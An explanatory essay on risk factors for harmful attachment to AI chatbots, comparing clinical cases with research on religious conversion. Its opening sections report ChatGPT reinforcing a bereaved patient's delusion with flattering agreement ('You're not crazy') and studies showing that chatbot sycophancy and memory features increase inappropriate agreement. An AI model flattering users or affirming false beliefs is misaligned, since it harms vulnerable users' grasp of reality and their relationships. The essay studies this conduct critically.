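# Life transitions and weak social ties as risk factors for harmful attachment to AI chatbots

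## What has to be predicted: harmful attachment to a chatbot

Harmful AI attachment is a bond with a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Replika, that damages the user's health, relationships, work or grasp of reality. It takes two forms. In emotional dependence, a user relies on the chatbot for comfort or company, cannot easily cut down, and lets it crowd out other people or duties. In AI-reinforced belief, a user's false or unsupported idea becomes firmer or more elaborate because the chatbot agrees with it. Doctors and AI companies want to know who is likely to be harmed. Sociologists of religion have long studied a similar question, who joins a new and unpopular faith, and they point to upheaval in a person's life and weak ties to people outside the faith. Whether these factors also apply to chatbots depends first on exactly what one is trying to predict.

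### A case from San Francisco

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first clinical accounts of a psychosis that began during chatbot use. The patient, Ms. A, was a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine. She had diagnoses of depression, generalized anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, and took an antidepressant (venlafaxine) and a prescription stimulant (methylphenidate). She had never been psychotic or manic before. She had worked with language models, the systems behind chatbots, and understood how they operate. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

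After a stretch on call that left her 36 hours short of sleep, she began using ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. She asked it about mundane things, but also whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was meant to find. Through another sleepless night she gave the chatbot details about him, pressed it to "unlock" more, and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed his "digital footprints" and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, so that she could build an AI that sounded like him. As her conviction grew, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

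Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, speaking fast and jumping between ideas. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors withheld the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotic drugs in turn. On the third, with a sedative for sleep, her delusions cleared completely, and she went home after seven days. Doctors diagnosed "unspecified psychosis" but had not yet ruled out bipolar disorder.

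Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted both earlier drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, had it act as a therapist, and talked with it at length about a possible romance. By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, short of sleep again after air travel, she relapsed. She believed once more that she was in touch with her brother, and that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. The same antipsychotic worked, and she left the hospital after three days. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

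Pierre and colleagues read her chat logs and concluded that the chatbot helped the first delusions to form. They also say that the second set arose largely without its encouragement, and they list other things that could have made her ill: the mood disorder, the stimulant, the lack of sleep, and a tendency to "magical thinking" that she described herself. The bereavement does not fit easily into any theory about life transitions. A turning point is a moment when old routines and duties have ended or failed and a person must or can do something different. The bereavement was three years earlier, which is a long time for such a moment to last, and the recent disruption in her life was the lack of sleep.

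### Dependence, belief and psychosis

Psychosis is a disturbed grasp of reality that can involve delusions (fixed beliefs that contrary evidence does not shift), hallucinations, or disorganized speech and thought. In her first episode, Ms. A had both psychosis and an AI-reinforced belief. Evidence of dependence is weaker, because she had only recently started using the chatbot and Pierre and colleagues describe no failed attempt to cut down.

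Each of the three can occur alone. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the case, describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health. She tells ChatGPT about an ache, and it sensibly replies that the ache sounds normal and lists the signs that should send her to a doctor. Then she asks again, 20 times a day. The answer is right every time, so the chatbot reinforces no false belief, but seeking reassurance has become a habit that may feed her anxiety. At the severe end, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma and colleagues, describes conversations in which users called Claude a spouse, panicked or wept over message limits, and dismissed human partners as inferior. A person can do all of this while knowing that the chatbot is a program.

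Belief without dependence or illness is probably the most common of the three. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports experiments in which people took advice from a chatbot about a conflict with someone else. Those who got an agreeable chatbot became less willing to repair the conflict than those who got a less agreeable one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The effect appeared across a broad population, so it does not require a special vulnerability. A one-sided view of a quarrel is far from a delusion, but the line between them is hard to draw. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses a user who firmly believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them, keeps believing it against the evidence, and loses a marriage over it.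 The paper places such a belief at the lower end of the pathological range. Believing that AI is conscious cannot be a symptom by itself, since roughly 10 to 20 percent of American adults in a July 2026 YouGov poll held that AI systems already are.

Psychosis without either of the others is far older than chatbots. In 1810 a London apothecary published an account of the delusions of James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called the "air loom" was influencing him.

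Most attachments to chatbots are not a medical problem. Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that companies build these systems to win affection and trust, so users predictably feel both, just as viewers grieve for a character when a film is designed to make them. Feeling heard may ease loneliness, especially for people whom nobody else listens to. In an American Psychological Association survey of psychologists, 54 percent were comfortable with some of their patients using chatbots for support, though 36 percent had patients who were growing dependent on one and 15 percent had seen distorted thinking or delusions. OpenAI estimates, as cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. At 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people,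 but the estimate covers possible signs of attachment and doesn't measure whether anyone's life got worse.

### Why clinicians dispute the term "AI psychosis"

Journalists usually call cases like Ms. A's "AI psychosis". Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis", because the shorter phrase implies that AI is the cause. He described three possibilities to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom, like the frequent showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic, which do not cause the mania. It may bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Or it may worsen or hasten an illness that was coming anyway. The chat logs are evidence against chatbot use being only a symptom in Ms. A's first episode, but that explanation fits her second episode rather well.

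Nielsen and Osler also think the term is too broad. They cite a definition that would cover any psychological symptom that worsens after long use of AI, including an anxious person's insomnia. They liken "AI-induced psychosis" to "job loss psychosis", and they argue that if chatbots could induce psychosis on their own, use on this scale should have produced many more cases. That is evidence against a strong, general effect, but it doesn't rule out a rare one. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) described AI psychosis as rare in its summary of a search of one American medical center's records.

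The symptoms also match psychosis poorly. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, find that the reported cases consist mostly of delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech that psychiatrists expect. They add that people already apply the label "AI psychosis" to intense emotional dependence, which looks more like a behavioral addiction. Carlbring and Andersson, in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that AI psychosis is a familiar illness in a contemporary form. The stigma of the word "psychotic" may also lead users to hide their attachment from friends or doctors who could help.

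Au Yeung and colleagues are undecided about a new diagnosis, but they see uses for the term. They think a name would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots, help regulators count cases, and put pressure on companies. They also see something new in the cases. Patients have long had delusions about radios, but unlike a radio, a chatbot replies to the patient and can add details to the delusion.

The breadth of the term "AI psychosis" is its worst fault for anyone who wants to predict harm. Loneliness might predict dependence but have little to do with delusions, while sleep loss might predict delusions but have little to do with dependence. A study that counted both outcomes as "AI psychosis" could easily miss both connections.

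### How agreement, memory and constant availability work

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Telling someone that a correct sum is correct is not sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the claim called for correction or at least a qualification.

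Developers first train a language model to continue text from a huge body of writing, then train it on sample conversations, and finally on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people pick the answer that flatters them in this last stage, so the model learns to flatter. Two papers from late 2026 weaken this explanation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of such choices. In the collection with the largest imbalance, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 36 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 25 percent. Across the collections, the lean toward agreement was often largest where the user was right. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. On tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before training on human choices were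 already at least 92 percent of their scores afterwards.

Those were small research models, and a company can still make a chatbot worse long after its release. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026, *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*).

Chatbot memory is software that companies build around the model. It stores notes about the user or draws on old conversations, and supplies this text to the model along with the new question. ChatGPT at first kept only "saved memories", such as a name or a diet. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it has drawn on all past conversations unless the user turns this off. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later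 asks what to have for lunch. The same feature could carry a conviction about a dead brother into later conversations.

It also appears to increase agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise varied widely by model; it was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real context from 38 people and found the largest increases with memory profiles. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems cause more sycophancy than giving the model the old conversations to read, and traces much of the increase to the step that extracts the notes.

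Availability is the simplest of the three. A friend who hears the same theory at four in the morning gets tired or irritated, or says something blunt. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) observe in *Characterizing the spiral* that a chatbot can keep generating replies indefinitely. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists lost sleep and social withdrawal as ways constant availability might raise the risk of psychosis, though the articles supporting that point are almost all theoretical. In Ms. A's case, the lack of sleep came first, and she spent the next night using the chatbot.

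### Telling a risk factor from a cause

A risk factor is anything more common among people who go on to have an outcome. Gray hair is a risk factor for heart attacks, but dyeing it doesn't lower the risk. A cause is something that alters the outcome when it changes. Smoking is a cause of heart attacks, so quitting helps prevent them. If heavy chatbot use predicts harmful attachment but doesn't cause it, a company may still be able to use it as a warning sign, but limiting people's hours would not prevent the attachment.

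Even identifying a risk factor requires a comparison group of people who did not have the outcome. If every guest who fell ill after a wedding had eaten the cake, that would be evidence against the cake only if the guests who stayed well had eaten less of it. Ms. A was bereaved, short of sleep and on a stimulant. Nobody knows how many people in the same position have asked a chatbot about a dead relative, found the answers odd or consoling, and come to no harm. Au Yeung and colleagues note that there are no good figures on heavy users who are unharmed.

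The last difficulty is that a retrospective account, which a person gives after a change in their life, may be reshaped by that change. A divorced man who remembers having doubts on his honeymoon may really have had them, or he may remember it that way because of the divorce. Ms. A's chat logs avoid this problem because they were written at the time, but she described her "longstanding" magical thinking after two hospital stays, which may have affected how she remembered it.

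Reports of harm also differ depending on who makes them. Morrin and colleagues analyzed 185 reports sent to a support group, 95 from affected users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. The second group reported isolation more often, by 54 percentage points. The two sets of reports came in separately, so the second group may have been describing worse cases. They may also have noticed what the users could not, and their form included a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from others. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the rarity of psychiatric histories in their reports is little evidence that the users lacked such histories.

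### Why researchers of conversion have something to offer

Researchers of religious conversion study how ordinary people adopt beliefs that those around them reject. Psychiatry starts from illness, which may be the right place to start with Ms. A. For users who were healthy beforehand, Augustin and colleagues think theories of schizophrenia are less relevant than comparisons with conspiracy belief and the way cults capture members, where people hear no dissent. Nielsen and Osler also make the comparison with cults, but note that a cult is a real community, while a chatbot user has only a simulated partner. The best-known model of conversion names seven conditions, including a turning point, weak outside ties (close relationships with people who could question the new belief) and intensive interaction with those who hold it. Ms. A had an old bereavement and at least one night of very intensive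 interaction. Pierre and colleagues suspect that preferring chatbots to human company is a warning sign, but they report almost nothing about whom she was seeing or talking to at the time.

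## Start from the conversion model: turning points, outside ties and intensive interaction

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) built the seven-condition model from the lives of 21 converts to a tiny religious group on the American West Coast. Its members expected God to restore the world to the state of the Garden of Eden by 1967. Earlier writers on religion had mostly assumed that something was wrong with people who join such groups, or that some deprivation or trauma had driven them to it. Lofland and Stark kept part of that idea in their first three conditions. The other four concern what was happening in a person's life when they met the group, and what happened between them and its members afterwards.

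### How Lofland and Stark studied the group

In 1959 a Korean missionary arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest. Lofland and Stark call her Miss Lee, and the names in their paper are pseudonyms. A former professor of social welfare, she brought the teachings of Mr. Chang, who had proclaimed himself "Lord of the Second Advent". In two years she won five committed followers. Two of the women left their husbands and children, the local clergy and public turned against the group, and in December 1960 it moved to a large city. There the members shared houses, paid their wages from menial jobs into a common fund and spent their free time looking for recruits. By the end of 1964 the group had more than 150 adherents. According to *Conversion*, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, this was the beginning of the Unification Church, whose members the press later called Moonies.

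Lofland and Stark were graduate students who wanted to watch people convert instead of reading about it in a library. They observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963, and less closely for another year. They also interviewed converts, relatives, workmates, neighbors, clergymen, and people who had shown interest but never joined. According to Michael Mickler's history of the church, quoted in the blog post *From "The World Savers" to "Doomsday Cult"* (2011), Lofland lived with the members from March 1962 until January 1963, when the missionary told him to leave. She had expected a neutral history and found him sarcastic.

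Watching people convert has a great advantage over asking them about it later. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark recalls that members who had learned the doctrine said it was central to their conversion, whereas he and Lofland had seen friendship come first. But Lofland and Stark didn't see everyone in their paper convert. The first five converts, whose stories the paper tells in the most detail, had joined by the end of 1960, more than a year before the observation began. For these five, Lofland and Stark relied on retrospective accounts and on what other people remembered.

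They had full information on all seven conditions for 15 of the 21 converts, and everything they knew about the other six was consistent with the model. But they had built the model from the same people, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the converts were white, Protestant and under 35, from small towns and the lower middle class.

### The funnel

The group meant to convert all of America, so every American was in principle a potential recruit. Lofland and Stark picture their model as a funnel, in which each condition leaves fewer people available. The first three conditions are lasting and acute tension, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and a search for a new faith. Lofland and Stark call these predisposing because they exist before a person meets the group. The four situational conditions are a turning point, an affective bond with a member, outside ties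 that are missing or don't restrain the person, and intensive interaction with members. Lofland and Stark thought all seven conditions were necessary and together sufficient for conversion.

Conditions that are each common could together produce a very rare result. If one person in five met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only about one person in 78,000 would meet all seven. The conditions surely overlap in real life, so the true proportion would be higher, but any one of them could still be common among people who never join anything.

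The conditions can arise in any order, since the model sequences them by when each becomes relevant to the conversion. Two of the early converts, Bertha and Minnie Mae, were neighbors who spent their days together near the local store. Their friendship had nothing to do with religion until Bertha began to believe the missionary, which gave Minnie Mae a bond with a convert.

### What converts brought with them

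Lofland and Stark use "tension" to mean a felt gap between the life a person wants and the one they have. Merwin dreamed of a business empire. He bought and furnished a large house to turn into student lodgings, but the city then condemned the building and he went bankrupt. His workmate Elmer saw himself as a scholar and inventor, but he had failed at two colleges and could hardly speak above a whisper. Minnie Mae had married young, was unhappy with her husband, and kept the television on from when she got up until the station went off the air.

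Lofland and Stark thought the converts' troubles were similar to those of many other Americans, and that plenty of people endured worse. They believed converts differed in feeling their troubles more acutely and for longer than most people do. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, object that Lofland and Stark gave no evidence for this difference.

The second condition is that a person sees their problems in religious terms. People can also respond to unhappiness by divorcing, drinking, burying themselves in work, seeing a psychiatrist, taking up radical politics, or just putting up with it. Several people met other conditions but saw their troubles as psychiatric, and they did not convert. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital because he could not decide which explanation to accept.

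The third condition is that the person has given up on conventional churches and is looking for something better. One man went to Religious Science in the morning and a fundamentalist service in the evening. Such people's beliefs matched the group's doctrine only loosely. They already believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everything, including each human life, exists for a purpose, but most did not expect a sudden end of the world until they joined. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, these predisposing conditions caused most of the difficulty when other researchers later applied the model to other groups.

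### Turning points: old troubles, new freedom

Minnie Mae had been unhappy in her marriage for some time before she met the missionary, so unhappiness alone can't explain why she converted when she did. By then, her children had also grown old enough not to need her at home all day. Lofland and Stark count this as a turning point. They think such a change makes people more aware of their problems and more eager to do something about them. It also removes some of their old duties, which gives them time for something new.

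All the converts had reached a turning point, or were about to, when they met the group. Bertha had just moved to a strange town. Elmer was back on his parents' farm after his second failure at college. Later converts included a graduate student who had just failed his qualifying examinations and a 17-year-old just out of high school. The usual turning points were moving, losing a job, and finishing or leaving school. Illness and the end of a marriage were less frequent, and Lofland and Stark do not mention bereavement.

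The turning-point condition is very broad because it includes changes that have not happened yet and depends on whether the person sees the moment as a turning point. Two college seniors qualified because they were in their last semester and had only vague plans. Most people under 35 could probably point to something similar in any year or two. If so, the condition would not narrow the pool of potential converts much. Snow and Phillips note that Lofland himself later called the concept "troublesome".

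### Affective bonds: friendship before belief

Lester was the most intellectual of the converts, a graduate student in linguistics who had dropped out of a seminary. He became strongly attached to Miss Lee and turned his life over to her. Weeks later he told an observer that he still had not fully reconciled her teachings with his intellect, but that she kept answering his questions and he was filling in the gaps. Miss Lee described her own conversion in Korea similarly. She felt alive and warm among Mr. Chang's followers before she agreed with the message, and she lived in his house until she decided the message was true.

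Lofland and Stark conclude that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". In their view, a bond with believers helps a person move from hearing a strange claim to believing it. Someone who finds the doctrine far-fetched would normally walk away, but someone who is fond of the believers keeps listening and gives them time to answer objections.

Many of these bonds predated the conversions. Bertha was the first American to accept the message, after growing close to Miss Lee. The next converts were her friends Minnie Mae and Alice, Alice's husband Merwin, and Merwin's workmate Elmer. All but Elmer lived in a hamlet of about half a dozen houses. The simpler explanation is that they followed one another, because it would be odd if so small a place happened to contain so many people whose characters suited them to the same obscure Korean faith.

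Other bonds formed in minutes. A young housewife saw Lester at a religious retreat and said she felt that he was her brother, though they had never met. When she sought him out, he took her to the beach and told her that the messiah was on earth. Lester was there to find recruits, which members did mainly by attending religious gatherings and pretending to be seekers. Lofland and Stark noticed sexual attraction in several attachments that led to conversion, but also in "quite a few that did not", so a strong feeling for a member was not enough by itself.

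### Outside ties: who notices, and who can object

The clearest case of a failed conversion is that of a newly married senior at the local state university. He had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee and was tentatively beginning to profess their beliefs. His wife tried to accept them too, but she seemed nervous and even ashamed at the group's gatherings. One night, just before a prayer meeting, he rushed in and announced in tears that he would have nothing more to do with the group. He still thought the message was probably true, and he took months to lose the last of his belief.

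In Lofland and Stark's account, he was torn between two attachments and chose his wife. His belief faded after he had stopped seeing the people who shared it, so she had not argued him out of it. This is only one case, and a different marriage might have had a different effect. But it suggests that an outside tie can stop someone from joining a group well before the tie changes what they think.

Most converts had nobody in that position. A few were almost entirely alone because they had recently moved or had fallen out with distant families. More often they knew plenty of people, but nobody close enough to notice the conversion or feel entitled to interfere. Lester was very active in campus religious life, where people knew him and appreciated his work, but none of them was a personal friend. He would have appeared well connected in a survey that counted acquaintances. Marriage is an equally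 poor measure, since two of the women left their husbands.

Even a close tie restrains someone only if the other person knows what is happening. A German immigrant in his early thirties was strongly attached to his mother, but she lived in Germany and he did not write to her about his new faith until months after he had firmly accepted it. She disowned him, but by then it made no difference. Some friends who did know were religious seekers themselves and encouraged the convert to keep investigating.

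Converts could also explain objections away. A soldier in Oklahoma wrote home about the movement, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. At first he was more hurt than he had ever been. Then he reflected that other members had suffered the same thing and that he now knew a little of the rejection Jesus had felt, so her letter confirmed his faith. He had already converted when she wrote, and her letter might have had more effect a few months earlier.

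The effects of outside ties and turning points are hard to separate in these cases. Lofland and Stark list a recent move as a common source of turning points and also as a reason some converts had no one close by. A move both ends old routines and takes a person away from their friends, so we cannot tell which of the two mattered just from knowing that converts had often moved.

### Intensive interaction: from assent to commitment

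Lofland and Stark distinguish verbal converts from total converts. Verbal converts professed the faith and struck the core members as sincere, but took no active part. Total converts also gave their time, energy and money. Lofland and Stark think the first six conditions are enough to produce a verbal convert, but a total convert also needs intensive interaction, which means daily or even hourly contact with people who are already committed.

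Bertha, Minnie Mae, Alice, Merwin and Elmer told Miss Lee they agreed with her many months before any of them did much for her cause. Then she moved into Alice and Merwin's house, and Elmer moved in too. Bertha and Minnie Mae lived within a few dozen yards. The five now saw her every day, and they became more and more involved in the group's work until they were fully committed to it.

Lofland and Stark describe how, in daily contact with a convert, members explained the smallest events of the day as moves in a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at its center. Somebody who hears this every day, rather than once, begins to interpret their own life that way. Members also talked constantly about the need for more recruits, which made it hard to go on believing and do nothing. When one person's faith wavered, others were there to call the doubt an "attack of Satan" and help them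 through it. People who accepted the doctrine but lived apart from the group did not take an active part.

Members understood this, and their highest priority was getting sympathizers to move into the shared houses. The German immigrant's older sister stayed in her own apartment for about 11 months despite sometimes unsubtle pressure to move in. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. Most people took a few weeks or months to go from assent to commitment, though a few took more than a year.

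Moving in was itself a large commitment, and the sister may have agreed to it because her faith was already growing. The outcome also overlaps with its supposed cause, since anyone who lives in a commune and shares their wages is already giving time and money. Bertha and Minnie Mae are better evidence because they stayed in their own homes and Miss Lee moved closer to them. However, Lofland and Stark relied on people's memories of that period.

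The distinction between verbal and total conversion matters for assessing harm because total converts gave up their wages and independence, while verbal converts could hold the same beliefs and still live ordinary lives.

### How far the authors thought the model would reach

Lofland and Stark warned that a model built on a few converts to one minor doctrine might have few features that apply elsewhere, but they offered it as a reasonable starting point for studying other groups. In a 1966 book on the same group, however, Lofland suggested that the model's application was "universal", Snow and Phillips report. By 1978 he was maintaining that he had intended it only as an example of how to build a model for one particular movement, according to Breschel in *Lofland, John*.

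Besides the number of converts, the study is limited by what it reports about people who did not convert. To show that the seven conditions are enough for conversion, researchers would have to find the people who met all seven and check that they all converted. Lofland and Stark spoke to people who had lost interest, but they do not say how many there were or how many conditions each had met.

They were firmer about why these converts had joined this group and not another. They saw no deep affinity between the converts and the doctrine, and doubted that the group offered such people much that other unusual religions lacked. Its advantage was that its members were there at the time, made their case, befriended people and then spent a great deal of time with them.

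## Test the model against people who did not join

All 21 of Lofland and Stark's converts had reached a turning point or were about to. This is little help in predicting who will convert, because nobody counted turning points among people who did not join.

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 100 people joined a new religion, and 72 of them had recently lost a job, divorced or gone through a similar upheaval. If 72 percent of the other townspeople had too, then 1 percent of people with an upheaval joined, as did 1 percent of people without one, so knowing who had an upheaval would not help predict who joined. If only 24 percent of the others had, then about 3 percent of people with an upheaval joined, compared with 0.4 percent of people without one. That is a large difference, but about 97 percent of people with an upheaval still did not join.

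The 72 percent is a real figure, from Snow and Phillips' study of American Buddhists. They had no matching figure for everyone else.

### Testimonies from American Buddhists

For a year and a half, Snow took part in the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement from Japan. Members chanted to a small sacred scroll to gain material, physical and spiritual benefits, and they hoped to build a new civilization by persuading everyone to chant. Unlike the Unification Church, the movement was not communal, and members kept their jobs and family lives. Snow went to meetings about three nights a week as a nominal convert, and some members did not know he was studying them.

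He and Phillips also drew a random sample of 504 members' testimonies from the movement's newspaper, six for each month from 1966 to 1974, excluding two years of issues they couldn't obtain. Of these, 330 contained enough information about the member's earlier outlook, possible turning points and route into the movement. The members had belonged for 20 months on average. Most were committed, and the movement used the paper partly to attract recruits, so the sample leaves out people who tried chanting and gave it up.

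Among the 330, 16 percent had been out of work, 14 percent had divorced or separated, 12 percent mentioned military service or the draft, and 11 percent had dropped out of school. The rest of the 72 percent had spent time in an institution, come close to death, or attempted or considered suicide. Another 21 percent said they had been hippies or wanderers. Including them brings the total to about 93 percent, but such a loose definition would probably cover a large share of young Americans in those years.

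Snow and Phillips did find a rough comparison for tension, one of the other conditions. Members in the full sample described an average of three problems each from before they joined. In a 1957 University of Michigan survey of American adults, about 41 percent reported marital problems, 75 percent had had trouble raising their children, and 19 percent had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. This isn't a fair test, since the survey covered problems at any time in a person's life and the testimonies covered the period before joining. But it makes it hard to argue that having problems sets converts apart.

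Only 22 percent of the 330 had been looking for religious answers before they met the movement, while 35 percent had tried to solve their problems through drugs, alcohol, diet, exercise or sex. One young woman had thought of herself as a political revolutionary and decided after joining that "the real revolution" came through chanting. Snow and Phillips conclude that people can convert without already seeing their problems in religious terms or searching for a new faith. Greil and Rudy (1984) reply in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* that Snow and Phillips's measures were unlikely to pick up an earlier leaning toward the movement's ideas.

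### Problems and turning points that converts found after joining

One young man said in his testimony, "When I joined I didn't think I was burdened by any problems." By his account, he discovered his problems only after chanting had solved them. Another had thought he was "pretty cool", but after chanting for a while he decided he had been "a total loser".

Such statements make it harder to show that distress leads to conversion. The movement taught that people bring their misfortunes on themselves and can end them by changing themselves, so new members learned to look for faults in their own past. Snow and Phillips suggest that the problems in the testimonies may therefore be a product of conversion. Religious testimony also has a conventional plot, in which the speaker was lost and is now found, and details such as a happy childhood or a steady job don't fit it well.

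The same thing happened with turning points. Members often mentioned a divorce or a lost job, but they seldom called it a turning point. A nurse who had belonged to the movement for some time said hers was a convention in San Diego, after which she felt a new confidence at work. A shop worker said hers was the moment when the movement's leader, sitting five seats away, turned and waved. Both women were already members, so these moments cannot be why they joined.

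Snow and Phillips propose that a turning point is more a consequence of conversion than a cause. That fits the nurse and the shop worker, but not a divorce that happened before the person had heard of the movement. Greil and Rudy would trust a convert's statement that she had just moved to San Francisco more than her statement that it was a time of great tension. Other people can check the date of a move or a divorce, but not a past mood. The unreliability of retrospective accounts is therefore a strong objection to evidence about how converts felt, but a weaker one to evidence about what had happened to them. Whether divorces and lost jobs are more common among future converts than among other people remained an open question.

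### Why Snow and Phillips kept two conditions

Most of the 330 people in the sample had come to the movement through someone they already knew (58 percent through friends and 24 percent through relatives). So had 13 of the 15 most active members of Snow's own chanting group. Strangers had recruited the other 18 percent of the sample on the street. Snow judged from the street recruits he knew that they converted only if they became attached to somebody in the group.

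Intensive interaction began as soon as a newcomer agreed to attend. The group held discussion meetings four evenings a week. The member who had brought the newcomer in became their "Junior Group Leader". This member visited them at home, helped them chant correctly, answered questions, and took them out to recruit others. Leaders warned that a new member who lost touch with their Junior Group Leader was "likely to fall away".

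Snow and Phillips therefore kept the affective bond and intensive interaction, and argued that conversion to any group is highly improbable without them. A friend can explain an unfamiliar movement and make its claims more credible, and is also harder to refuse. They accepted that most converts were already curious. But people are curious about many things, and in their view only close and frequent contact explains how one of these interests becomes the center of someone's life.

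However, they hold these two conditions to a lower standard than the others. They reject the evidence on tension partly because it lacks a control group, but they have no control group for friendship either. Members must have invited many friends who came once or not at all. If friends make most of the invitations, most recruits will come through friends, even if a friend's invitation is no more persuasive than a stranger's. The two conditions do rest on better observations, because Snow watched much of the interaction as it happened, and converts are less likely to misremember who invited them than how they felt.

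### People who went to a workshop and left

The Unification Church recruited through residential workshops, so researchers could find people who had come close to joining. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, Barker (2011) describes following more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety percent did not join, and most of those who did had left voluntarily within two years. In its review of her book on the study, The Spectator (1984) reported that 10 percent joined for more than a week and 4 percent were full-time members two years later.

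Barker concluded that the Church's methods were neither irresistible nor irreversible, contrary to what many people then believed. The methods may still have had some effect, since 4 percent is a high rate for a two-day workshop that asks people to change their whole lives. By these figures, any way of predicting conversion also has to do better than guessing that no guest will join, which would be right nine times out of ten.

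Without such counts, people's impressions of how many members there were could be far too low or far too high. Students in Helsinki told Barker that there were no Unification Church members in Finland, but she had had coffee with five of them about half an hour earlier. A month later, students in British Columbia told her that there were hundreds in the province, but there were only four, and it took her a couple of days to find them.

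The most useful comparison comes from Marc Galanter, an American psychiatrist who studied 104 workshop guests at around the same time. Of these guests, 71 percent left after the first two days, 20 percent stayed longer but dropped out later, and 9 percent eventually joined. The late dropouts accepted the Church's beliefs about as much as the joiners did, but they had more ties to people outside the Church, as Greil and Rudy also report.

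This is the best evidence in the conversion literature that weak outside ties matter. It includes people who did not join, and because the two groups believed about equally, the difference in ties can't simply reflect a difference in belief. It also resembles Lofland and Stark's story of the student who chose his wife over the group while still half convinced of its message. But 9 percent of 104 is about nine people, compared with roughly 20 late dropouts, and two or three fewer friendships could change the result substantially. The joiners also had a stronger need for company than the guests who did not join, so perhaps that need made them join and their weak outside ties were only another sign of it.

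Galanter's guests scored lower on a test of well-being than a matched group of non-members. Greil and Rudy knew of no other study that had measured tension during conversion instead of asking about it later. Unhappiness might lead people to try a workshop, and a lack of outside ties might then make them more likely to stay. If so, a researcher who compared only the guests would underestimate the effect of unhappiness, because few contented people would have attended.

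Barker's questionnaires suggest that personal traits matter as well as interaction. BRIN's catalogue of British religious data lists responses from 224 members and 217 workshop guests, and Barker also surveyed people with no connection to the Church. According to Greil and Rudy, several attitudes and emotional traits distinguished the converts from both other groups. Nearly all the guests had received the same attention from the same hosts, so it is not surprising that their characters made some difference to how they responded.

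### Converts compared with the general population

If tension made people convert, converts should report more of it than similar people who did not convert. Max Heirich tested this in 1977 with Catholics who had taken up Pentecostal worship. Many of them reported high stress, but so did a matched sample of people outside the movement, and the difference was not significant. If Heirich had interviewed only the converts, their stories of troubled lives would have seemed convincing. Regular attendance at Mass did not explain who converted either.

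Heirich's converts still had to recall their past. A better design measures people first and waits to see who converts. In a three-year study reported by PsyPost, 46 of 455 people who were not Christians at the start had become Christians by the end. The researchers found no evidence that personality, values or psychological symptoms predicted who converted. With only 46 converts, they could have missed a modest effect, and becoming a Christian is usually a less drastic step than moving into a commune. The converts' anxiety and stress fell during the study, and they came to value honesty and forgiveness more, so a researcher who met them only at the end might have concluded that calm, forgiving people are drawn to Christianity.

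In *Religious Conversion of Adolescents*, Kox, Meeus and Hart (1991) tested Lofland and Stark's model on 92 young people in the Netherlands, with mixed results. They found the model's seven conditions "fairly adequate" as a set, but not as an account of how conversion proceeds. They concluded that religious groups attracted these adolescents by offering friends and a new outlook that freed them from their problems. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) cite the same study as evidence that such models have had limited success in predicting who converts. Both assessments can be right, because a condition may be more common among converts yet still so common among other people that it is a poor predictor of conversion.

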